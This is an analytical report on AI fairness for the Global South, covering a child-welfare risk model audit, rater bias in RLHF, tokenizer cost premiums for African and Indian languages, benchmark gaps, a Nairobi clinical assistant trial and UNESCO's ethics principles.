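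The rarity of separation lowers the share of alerts that are correct. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that it inflates the AUC, which isn't quite right, because the AUC compares one child from each group however large the groups are. If 30% of children were separated instead of 0.3%, a model that ranked them equally well and used the same cut-off score would still have an AUC of 0.94 and detect 73% of the separated children, but about 87% of its alerts would be correct.

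The audit recommended that messages to caseworkers centre on the detection rate, which would discourage them from treating a child without an alert as safe. But a system can reach 100% detection by flagging everyone, so caseworkers also need to know that only about one alert in 23 is correct. A false alert does a family little harm if it leads to an offer of help with school costs, but it may do a great deal if it leads to an investigation. An alert counts as false if no separation followed, so some of the 186,500 children may still be in serious danger, and the dataset can't show how many.

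### Children the records miss

The audit also found that the model predicted high risk for children with national citizenship at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children. The auditors thought the more likely explanation was that the data missed foreign children, since many migrants lack a national identification number. A child whose records nobody can link looks much like a child with no problems. But foreign children might really be safer, and telling which explanation is right would take evidence from outside the registers, such as a household survey that reaches migrant families.

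Indigenous children, by contrast, received higher risk scores, even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Non-indigenous children's predicted risk was 0.78 times that of indigenous children. Other variables can carry much of the same information. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, so if indigenous families are poorer on average, their children will tend to score higher. Leaving out indigenous status also made the disparity harder to monitor, and the auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

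This ratio doesn't prove error either, because Indigenous children may in fact be separated from their families more often. If so, separation records don't show whether these children suffer more harm or whether the agency is quicker to remove them.

The choice of variables favoured explanations of risk that involve mothers. Forty variables describe mothers and 15 describe fathers, so the dataset contains little about a father's conduct that could raise a child's score. Having information about the mother roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction, while having information about the father was associated with a much lower chance.

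The model's least supported predictions are for 16- and 17-year-olds and for children with no information about their parents. The developers excluded both groups from training and testing, but the model still scores them every month. The 73% figure doesn't cover these children, and nobody measured how well the model works for them. The audit reports a high disparity ratio for ages 14 to 17, but since the test data included no 16- or 17-year-olds, that ratio presumably describes only 14- and 15-year-olds.

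### From ratings to a reward

Chatbots learn much of what counts as a right answer from people who compare replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see different answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

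This last step can turn a majority preference among raters into nearly uniform output. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a secular message of condolence and 30% prefer one that mentions God. The reward model then scores the secular message about 0.85 higher. Because the chatbot gets a higher score for the secular message, it may write that one almost every time if the penalty is weak. Adding a few raters from a country where most people would choose the religious message changes the score slightly but may not change what users read.

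Raters can also choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday prompts. The replies differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all of the models' answers in English fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

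Developers usually sample several answers from models for raters to choose between. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one. The figure rose to 60% when they asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values. A company could therefore hire raters in every country and still learn little about religious users, because the raters would seldom see a religious answer.

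### Where raters live

Most large developers don't say where their raters are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The companies averaged 31% on the 12 questions about how they acquire data, which include where their data workers are located and what instructions those workers are given. OpenAI satisfied one of the 12, xAI none and IBM all.

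According to RESET's *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*, the United States has more data workers than any other single country, but the great majority of the workforce lives in the Global South, though the article gives no figures. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, mentions people in the United States who were improving Google's Gemini models in 2025 and people in Dublin who were doing AI training work for Meta in 2026. Dosunmu and Waithira (2025), in *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models*, describe a man in Nairobi who labels video clips for Chinese AI. Together these reports show that some AI training work is done in the North and that some of the work done in the South is for China, but they don't show what share of ratings comes from each place.

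More is known about public datasets. An early, widely used set from Anthropic contains comparisons by 115 people, all in English. PRISM, a later set, has 1,500 raters from 75 countries, but more than 40% are in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 99% of the comparisons are in English. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM to build reward models for individual countries. Seven countries had many comparisons, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, but none of the seven is in South or Southeast Asia. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 raters in the same five countries as their survey, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

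Recruitment limits who can judge a model. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge the models in *PLURAL*, their study of national values, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants there, so they could recruit only in India, Brazil and Japan. They built their dataset without raters, using language models to turn answers from national surveys into about 500,000 preferences between chatbot replies. Training on it moved models closer to the target countries' values. Drawing on nationally representative samples is a gain, but the preferences still depend on a language model's interpretation of what, for example, a Zimbabwean's answer about obedience in children implies for a chatbot.

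### Whether location changes the ratings

On everyday prompts, location seems to matter less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within each of the five countries and strong similarities between them. An Indian and an American asking for travel tips or a wedding toast did not reliably hold opposing values.

Agarwal and colleagues found much sharper national differences in the survey answers behind their dataset. They took 100 respondents each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and trained a simple classifier to predict a person's country from their answers. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

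These results are compatible. International values surveys cover topics such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, which rarely come up when a chatbot recommends a hotel. The classifier could also identify a person's country by combining many small differences, even if people within that country disagreed a good deal. Location probably matters most for ratings on religion, family, sex and authority.

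Choices on the everyday prompts do suggest a national difference. Each respondent saw four replies, one of which was the ordinary answer from Meta's model Llama. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The ordinary answer therefore suited Americans best, which fits the claim that such models assume an American user. However, the gap may partly reflect careless answering, which would pull a country's figure towards 25%, or translation, since respondents outside the United States mostly read translated text.

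Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than their values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If these interpretations differ by country, developers need to write a clearer question before they consider building separate models. People also rate things they have no settled opinion about. In the researchers' tests, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the gap between two countries' ratings could come from this inconsistency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress at work might also shift ratings, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

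### Whose norms the instructions contain

Paid raters apply a client's instructions, whereas volunteers in a survey report their own preferences. A rater in rural Kenya, for example, might work under guidelines written in California that require her to prefer any answer advising a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. She may know that no ambulance will come and that getting a ride from a neighbour with a motorbike is better advice. If she follows the guidelines, her rating will be the same as one from San Francisco. A count of raters by country therefore measures only where they work, which can differ from the country whose norms their ratings record.

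The selection of raters can further narrow the range of views. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite research reporting that about half of the raters in OpenAI's early work were Filipino or Bangladeshi. For GPT-3, the company chose raters who often agreed with each other. This makes ratings more consistent, but where values differ it can also exclude people with unusual views. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the 40 contractors they used were "clearly not representative" of the people the models would affect.

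*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models consistently matched survey answers from Bangladesh poorly, as well as those from Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar. This only suggests that having Bangladeshi raters is not enough to align a model with Bangladeshi opinion, since Bangladeshis may not have rated the models in that study, and pretraining data also affect the opinions models express.

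Instructions can also require raters to apply local norms. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several cultures, raters must judge whether a response enables harm "within the legal and social context of the target locale". Volunteers in Pakistan and Bangladesh helped to judge the responses for their own countries. The benchmark's design therefore matches raters' location to the norms they apply. A fair test of how much each matters would vary the raters' country and their instructions separately.

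### Judgements that do not depend on place

An engineer could object that most of this is irrelevant to much of what a model learns, because the correct answer is often the same everywhere. Seventeen times six is 102 in every country. The man in Nairobi was deciding whether videos of breaking waves and a yoga pose were in slow motion, and a labeller in Shenzhen would presumably give the same answers. For tasks like these, hiring people in more countries is fair to workers but does little to improve accuracy.

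The objection is sound for questions whose answers can be checked without relying on the rater's judgement. Ratings may even be the wrong tool for these questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, so it is better to have a program check arithmetic. Still, a rater's local habits can affect how they mark it. Indians write a hundred thousand as 1,00,000, which a rater unfamiliar with this format might mark as a mistake.

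Safety labels suggest that agreement declines gradually as questions become more cultural. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared human reviewers with an AI judge on prompts in South Asian languages. Their agreement was 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.56 on ambiguous prompts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found strong agreement on clearly safe or harmful items and much less on culturally sensitive ones. Part of that gap results from the labelling rule, which also classed an item as "sensitive" when the annotators reached no majority.

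People from the same country also disagree. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers in each country rated how sensitive an item was in their culture, and their agreement averaged only 0.50 on a similar scale. A single Indonesian annotator therefore can't determine what Indonesians in general find offensive.

Many ordinary answers combine facts that hold everywhere with advice that depends on where the reader lives. An answer about malaria might give the right drug dose for a 20-kilogram child, which is the same in Lusaka and London, and then add "ring your doctor in the morning", which is good advice in only some places. A pharmacist anywhere could check the dose, but judging the advice takes someone who knows the local clinics.

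Official records complicate the distinction, because a fact that anyone can check may still be a poor prediction target. Two honest clerks on different continents would agree on whether a file shows that an agency separated a child from her family. They could still disagree about whether separation is a good measure of harm, and the developers of the child-welfare system settled that question before any caseworker saw a score.

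## Cost, accuracy and content for users in the Global South

Before a language model processes text, its tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so text that splits into more tokens costs more to process. It also takes longer to generate and fills more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. The tokenizer learns from a dataset how to split text, so the languages in that dataset affect the price of an answer, regardless of its quality.

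### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with a vocabulary of single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the training text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, demonstrate the method on the text "she_shakes_shoes", with an underscore for each space:

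1. "s" and "h" occur together three times, more often than any other pair, so "sh" becomes a token.
2. "_" and "sh" now occur together twice, as do "e" and "s". The algorithm picks one of these pairs, and "_sh" becomes a token.
3. "e" and "s" still occur together twice, so "es" becomes a token.

Every remaining pair occurs only once, so the algorithm stops. The text has gone from 16 tokens to nine.

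This tiny tokenizer splits "_shoes" into three tokens: "_sh", "o" and "es". The Swahili word for market, "_soko", is one letter shorter but takes five tokens. The training text contained all the letters in "_soko", but none of the word's letter pairs was common enough to merge.

A commercial tokenizer makes 100,000 or more of these merges, using a very large collection of text. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, takes three. If Amharic is rare in the training text, a single character can become three tokens.

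### The premium on African languages

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured this effect for 20 African languages. The main comparison ran 11 tokenizers on professional translations of the same sentences. For each language L, the study calculated

F(L) = tokens ÷ words

P(L) = F(L) ÷ F(English)

GPT-5's tokenizer needs 1.22 tokens per word for English and 8.97 for Amharic, so Amharic's premium P is 7.4. Across the 19 languages with translations, the median premium is 1.88, and premiums range from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, which has its own West African script. The translations do not include Nigerian Pidgin, but in a separate set of news texts its premium was only 1.03, as one would expect of a language that takes most of its words from English.

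All 19 languages had a premium above 1 on all 11 tokenizers. The premium depends much more on script and the amount of text online than on geography. Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch, has the same premium as Hausa on GPT-5's tokenizer, and the languages written in Latin letters average 1.76.

### Counting all the tokens

Somide treats P as the number of times more tokens that speakers of a language pay for the same meaning. That is right only if both languages use the same number of words. A customer pays for all the tokens in a text, and the ratio of total tokens is

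tokens(L) ÷ tokens(English) = P(L) × words(L) ÷ words(English)

Amharic often expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so P overstates its cost. Churchill and Skiena counted total tokens sentence by sentence and found a ratio of 5.91 for Amharic on GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-5 also uses. Together, the two results imply that the Amharic translations contain about 80% as many words as the English. This estimate is approximate because the studies used different sentences from the same collection and averaged them differently.

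Somide estimates that an Amharic service handling a million queries a month on GPT-5 would cost $1.35 million a year, compared with $183,000 in English, assuming equal word counts in the two languages. The corrected ratio of 5.91 lowers the Amharic figure to about $1.08 million. Zulu and Kinyarwanda also express a lot in each word, so their estimated premiums are probably too high as well.

P can also understate the cost. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares 13,732 social media posts in Hinglish (Hindi typed in Latin letters and mixed with English) with human translations into English. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.61 tokens per word for Hinglish and 1.36 for English, so P is 1.18. But the Hinglish posts also contain 8% more words than their translations, so they use 1.28 times as many tokens in total.

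Arimbur and colleagues also calculated total-token ratios for every Indian language in the collection of translated sentences, and the table gives a selection. Sarvam AI is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
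| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 2.37 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 11.78 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 2.06 | 1.78 |

Employees of Havon AI, a Mumbai company, wrote the study. They have designed their own tokenizer, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones do badly. They have published their code and raw counts for others to check.

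Tokenizers built in India do not suit all Indians equally well. Sarvam-1 is very efficient for Hindi and Bengali, but it splits Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, into over seven times as many tokens as English. Sarvam's later tokenizer corrected this. Indian tokenizers are also more efficient for text in a language's own script, although many Indians type in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi in Latin letters needs 40% as many tokens as the same text in Hindi script. With GPT-4o's, the two versions need about the same number, and with Sarvam-30B's, the Latin version needs 23% more.

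The ratio also varies widely among Southeast Asian languages. Churchill and Skiena found that with GPT-4o's tokenizer it was 1.50 for Vietnamese and 8.10 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

### A penalty that designers can reduce

Amharic's premium fell from 9.7 on Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.1 on Llama 4. The newer tokenizer needs 69% fewer tokens for the same Amharic sentences, so word counts can't explain the fall. According to Somide, Meta had enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and trained Llama 4 on 200 languages, with ten times as much multilingual text as before.

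A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee this result. GPT-5's tokenizer is about as large as Llama 4's, but its premium for Amharic is 7.4. N'Ko's premium stayed at about 8.9 with Llama 4. Qwen 3, a Chinese model with a smaller vocabulary than Llama 4, has the lowest N'Ko premium, at 6.0. The developer decides which languages get a share of the vocabulary, and a more even division need not increase the number of tokens used for English. Llama 4 uses slightly fewer tokens per English word than Llama 3.1.

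Developers can also reduce the penalty after training. Churchill and Skiena added tokens for missing characters to a small Llama model without retraining it, and the model's internal representations of sentences often stayed similar. They call this work preliminary and recommend choosing a better vocabulary at the start.

Price differences between models can matter more than the tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues priced a hypothetical customer-support bot handling 100,000 chats a month. On GPT-4o it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. On Sarvam's largest model, the Odia version would cost about 5,100 rupees, less than a tenth of the cost of the English version on GPT-4o. A business in Odisha could therefore avoid most of the extra cost of using Odia by switching models, if the cheaper one answers well enough, which the study did not test.

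Exchange rates can affect cost as much as a moderate token premium. According to Somide, a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026. That raised the naira cost of every dollar-priced bill in Nigeria by 51%, while the token premium for Hausa is 35%.

Users of a free chatbot don't pay by the token, but the context window still holds less of their language. GPT-5's window holds about a sixth as much content in Amharic as in English, by the total-token ratio. A farming advice service that gives the model crop guides and weather reports with each question would have to leave most of them out or supply them in English.

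### What an English score hides

AfroBench-Lite tests models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. The table shows average scores out of 100, compiled by Azime and colleagues. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores don't describe current models.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
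| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The English scores differ by only 1.5 points. A hospital in Kigali that chose a model by its English score would have seen almost no difference between Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 scored over 23 points higher in African languages. (Gemini's seven English task scores actually average 81.6, not the reported 79.7, which would make its gap about 15 points.)

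The gap between English and African languages also varies by task, which the averages don't show. At working out what a user wanted, GPT-4.1 scored 84.4 in African languages and 87.8 in English, but in mathematics it scored 59.9 and 82.4. Translating into African languages was the hardest task, so a model may interpret a request in Shona correctly and still write a poor answer in that language.

Differences between languages can be even larger. On three AfroBench tasks, Somide found that GPT-4o averaged 74 in Swahili and 37 in Wolof. In one set of results from *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test about local culture that includes pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79% right in Amharic and 51% in Oromo, both spoken in Ethiopia. It got 82% in Hausa and 52% in Igbo, both spoken in Nigeria. A company that tested only in Amharic could badly overestimate how well its product works for Ethiopians.

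A different weakness of translated benchmarks is that they keep the subjects chosen for the original questions. Much of AfroBench-Lite, including its mathematics and general-knowledge questions, is translated from English. Scores are comparable across languages because the questions are the same. But a Yoruba question about the US Congress tests whether a model can read Yoruba and doesn't test whether it can explain how to register land in Ibadan.

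In *On the missing data layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that Latin America has too few benchmarks of its own, so companies and governments buy models without knowing how well they will perform locally. For example, a pest detector trained on European or North American farms may fail to recognise the pests that matter in Argentina. They also argue that medical transcription data in the Spanish of Buenos Aires can't replace Colombian data, because clinical vocabulary and pronunciation differ. The paper gives no measurements of these failures, and its authors are building the dataset index and benchmark they recommend.

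*AfrIFact* (2026) tests how well models check claims, including some about African culture and news. When given evidence to work from on these, GPT-5.2 was right 97.5% of the time in English and 81.9% on average in ten African languages, where it made about seven times as many mistakes. Without the evidence, the English score was the same and the African average was only slightly lower, at 79.6%. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been the language itself, not missing knowledge about Africa.

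GPT-5.2 scored lowest in Swahili, at 71.2%, compared with 78.0% in Twi and 79.2% in Wolof, even though Swahili has far more text online than either. The amount of text in a language is therefore not the only thing that affects the score. Errors or ambiguities in the test may also explain some of the difference.

### Will better models close the gap?

Many engineers expect the gap to close without balanced datasets. They think a model learns grammar, reasoning and general knowledge mostly from English and other languages with plenty of text, then applies what it has learned to languages with less, which researchers call transfer. They expect larger and better-trained models to transfer more, so a speaker of Igbo would benefit from progress that depends mainly on English text.

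African languages are rare in FineWeb2 and presumably in commercial training data too, yet GPT-4.1 scored within four points of its English result when recognising what users wanted in these languages. The gap between English and African languages on AfroBench-Lite was ten points smaller for Google's Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2, a model of the same size. On *AfrIFact*, the gap was 30 points for a small Gemma 3 model and 16 for GPT-5.2. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that models that reason step by step before answering were more accurate than others, and suggests that this helps most in languages with little training data.

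The gap therefore narrowed from one generation of models to the next, at least until GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's 16-point gap is not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 14-point gap, because the tests cover different tasks and languages. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and the best models of late 2026 may well have a smaller gap. Africa also started further behind than other regions. Azime and colleagues report regional average scores for three older models on simple classification and reading tasks. The best averages were 93 for western, northern and southern Europe, 87 for South Asia, 86 for Southeast Asia and 78 for Africa.

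Transfer can't provide facts that nobody has written down in any language the model learned from, such as a village's name for a maize disease or what a minibus ride costs this month. It can also carry over unsuitable assumptions along with useful skills. A model might write perfect Swahili but still answer as if the reader has a credit card and a family doctor. Accuracy in a language and the content of the answers therefore need separate tests.

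### The chatbot stories

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026), who both work at South African universities, studied the content produced by four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot). They asked the chatbots to complete short stories that opened with a named person either getting out of bed or collecting a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. They used 12 names suggesting different racial, ethnic and gender groups, which gave 96 stories. They also collected 16 answers to questions about economic development, for a total of 112 outputs.

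They found that characters with Black African names typically lived in townships or on the edges of cities, had little money, and felt burdened by their families' sacrifices. Characters with Afrikaner names had bursaries, university places and detailed plans. Women had rich emotional lives, while men had careers ahead of them. In the stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing.

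One result suggests that much of this comes from missing information about the user, and that supplying it can change the setting without new training data. ChatGPT placed a character named after Sioux McKenna, one of the researchers, in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna repeated the prompt while logged in to her own account, the character became a South African education researcher drinking rooibos tea.

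The answers about development mostly followed the approach of the World Bank and mainstream aid organisations. None mentioned Walter Rodney's theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment, or the work of the Egyptian economist Samir Amin. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, a critic of aid, came up once in the 16 answers. A student relying on these answers would miss an important part of the debate. However, the article doesn't report how many Western thinkers the chatbots named, so it can't show whether they left out Africans in particular or rarely named anyone.

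The study is small and describes itself as exploratory. The researchers collected one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, and a second attempt might have produced a quite different story. They also interpreted the stories themselves and don't say how many contained each feature.

The comparisons are harder to interpret because all three Afrikaner names are men's names, so comparing Nompilo with Schalk changes both race and gender. Some of the contrasts quoted in the article also seem to come from stories with different openings. Mthokozisi's story begins with him straightening his sheets, while Schalk's follows his exam success. A story about passing exams is likely to include plans for the future, whoever the character is.

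It is also unclear what a fair set of stories would look like. Poverty in South Africa varies with race, so even an accurate set would show some differences. The stories would be misleading if nearly every Black character were poor, because millions of Black South Africans are not. In a stronger study, researchers would collect perhaps 100 completions of the same opening for each name. Several people would record each character's home, work and family without seeing the names, and the researchers would compare the totals with census figures.

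McKenna and Tshuma attribute the patterns to training data dominated by the Global North, but they did not test this. Raters' preferences could have produced some of the same patterns, for instance if raters favored stories about overcoming hardship. A model's output can also be less varied than its training data, as with Stable Diffusion's battered Indian cars, so the patterns may not come from the data alone.

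### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

The best-studied case here of a model built elsewhere helping local users comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

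*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed visit records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

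In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They mainly tested whether the tool reduced treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts. Failures occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

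The groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult made patients healthier, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit because failures were rare.

The trial did find better records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI group. But the groups did not clearly differ in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Both studies assessed the quality of care largely from clinicians' notes, so a tool that checks those notes may improve them more than it improves care.

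Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a possible heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't establish how often this happens, but an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers could conceal such a benefit.

The advice was mostly sound. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Better training data for the model would not correct those decisions.

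Penda had to adapt the tool extensively, though it did not retrain the model. Its staff wrote instructions that included Kenyan clinical guidelines, information about Penda's practice, and examples of what should trigger each colour. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. In testing, it gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the standard for histories to suit its clinics. The benefit grew after managers began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

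Penda also had advantages that many clinics lack. It had used electronic records since 2017 and had already tried simpler decision software. Its clinical officers write their notes in English, so the model did not have to process patients' Swahili. A better prompt would be far from enough for a rural clinic with paper records.

The model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial. Judging by the total-token ratio, it would have cost about 24 cents if all the text had been in Amharic. That is still cheap compared with a doctor's time, but it would add up for a health ministry paying for millions of visits.

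### Causes and correlations

Tokenizers cause differences in cost because the bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. The merging procedure guarantees that the training text shapes the vocabulary. In Llama's case, the effect of a larger vocabulary can't be separated from that of more multilingual text, but Meta chose both.

A poor tokenizer may also make a model less accurate, but this is less certain. *The Token Tax* compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models in five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, languages that needed more tokens per word had lower accuracy. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 comparisons, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. But languages with little training text tend to have both problems, so the shortage of text could explain the pattern. Somide found essentially no correlation between the premium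 and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages. Amharic had by far the highest premium but scored much better than Wolof, which had one of the lowest.

Experiments that change the tokenizer give stronger evidence, and suggest that its effect on accuracy is small. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) reports small gains in African languages from a redesigned vocabulary. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) compared models trained with a standard tokenizer to models trained with tokenizers designed to treat languages more equally. With the fairer design, scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in six, mostly by amounts that could be chance. Developers can therefore make a tokenizer fairer without clearly losing accuracy, but this is unlikely to fix poor answers in a language like Wolof.

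The causal evidence on training text comes mainly from small models. Azime and colleagues found that African languages with more text in FineWeb2 tended to score higher, but this is only a correlation. FineWeb2's paired models did isolate the effect of the data, and *PLURAL* changed models' values by training them on survey-based preferences. Nobody ran a similar experiment on the chatbot stories.

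The Penda trial randomly assigned clinicians to use AI Consult, so the tool very probably caused the improvement in their notes. But every clinician in the AI group used the same model with the same Kenyan instructions, so the trial can't show how much the instructions or the model's training data contributed. To measure the effect of the instructions, a trial would have to give some clinicians the tool without them. Testing the effect of training data would require a second model, trained on Kenyan medical records but otherwise the same.

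## Why ethical principles leave dataset decisions unchanged

Developers could change many of the data choices behind these gaps, as Meta did with Llama 4's tokenizer. Governments, companies and international bodies have published hundreds of sets of ethical principles urging them to be fair, but these are general statements that name a value without a test, a responsible party or a penalty. A principle can change a dataset only if someone turns the value into a requirement, chooses a measurable test, gathers evidence, makes a particular organisation responsible for passing, and attaches a consequence to failure.

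The most widely adopted set of AI ethics principles is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, approved in 2021. Its text on fairness is more detailed than critics of vague principles might expect, so it is a good example for tracing the path from principles to dataset decisions.

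### From "fairness" to a Hausa phone line

Suppose a Nigerian health agency opens a phone line where parents describe a sick child's symptoms in Hausa. Software from a London company transcribes the call and tells the parent how soon to take the child to a clinic. The company trained the model on radio news and on recordings of young volunteers in Kano reading sentences into their phones. Many callers live farther west, around Sokoto, and speak a different dialect.

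The table sets what UNESCO's members agreed in 2021 beside what this invented service would still need.

| Link | In the Recommendation | Still missing for the phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness and non-discrimination "of any kind" | Nothing |
| Requirement | Training datasets that reflect each country's population | A list of the people who will call |
| Measurable test | Testable standards for safety and transparency, but not for fairness | A maximum error rate for each dialect |
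| Evidence | Impact assessments, public "where appropriate" | Results from Sokoto callers |
| Duty-holder | States and "AI actors", according to their role | A decision on who must record the missing speech |
| Consequence | Enforcement and remedies, which states should create | A penalty, or compensation for callers |

UNESCO's member states kept the value in full and part of the requirement. They agreed to keep evaluating whether the collection and selection of training data are adequate, and to pay particular attention to regions where data are scarce. They did less to establish a test. They asked for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors could judge systems objectively, but did not include fairness in that sentence. They also called for indicators of how AI affects disadvantaged groups, but set none.

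Further down the chain, the Recommendation mostly leaves the work to national governments. It assigns responsibility to AI actors according to their role, but the London company, the health agency and whoever recorded the volunteers could each argue that Sokoto speech was not part of their role. States monitor their own progress "according to their specific conditions", and the text sets no penalty for a state that does nothing.

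### Fair to whom?

UNESCO's members listed groups whose needs developers should consider, including different age groups, "different language groups", people with disabilities, and girls and women. Callers from Sokoto and Kano both speak Hausa, so the London company could truthfully say it had considered the needs of Hausa speakers even if it had considered only callers from Kano.

The requirement that datasets reflect the population applies to each state's own people, so a British policy would concern the population of Britain. The Recommendation also says that companies from countries with ethical standards should respect those standards when they sell to countries that may have none. But these are still the exporting country's standards, and they need not mention people in Sokoto.

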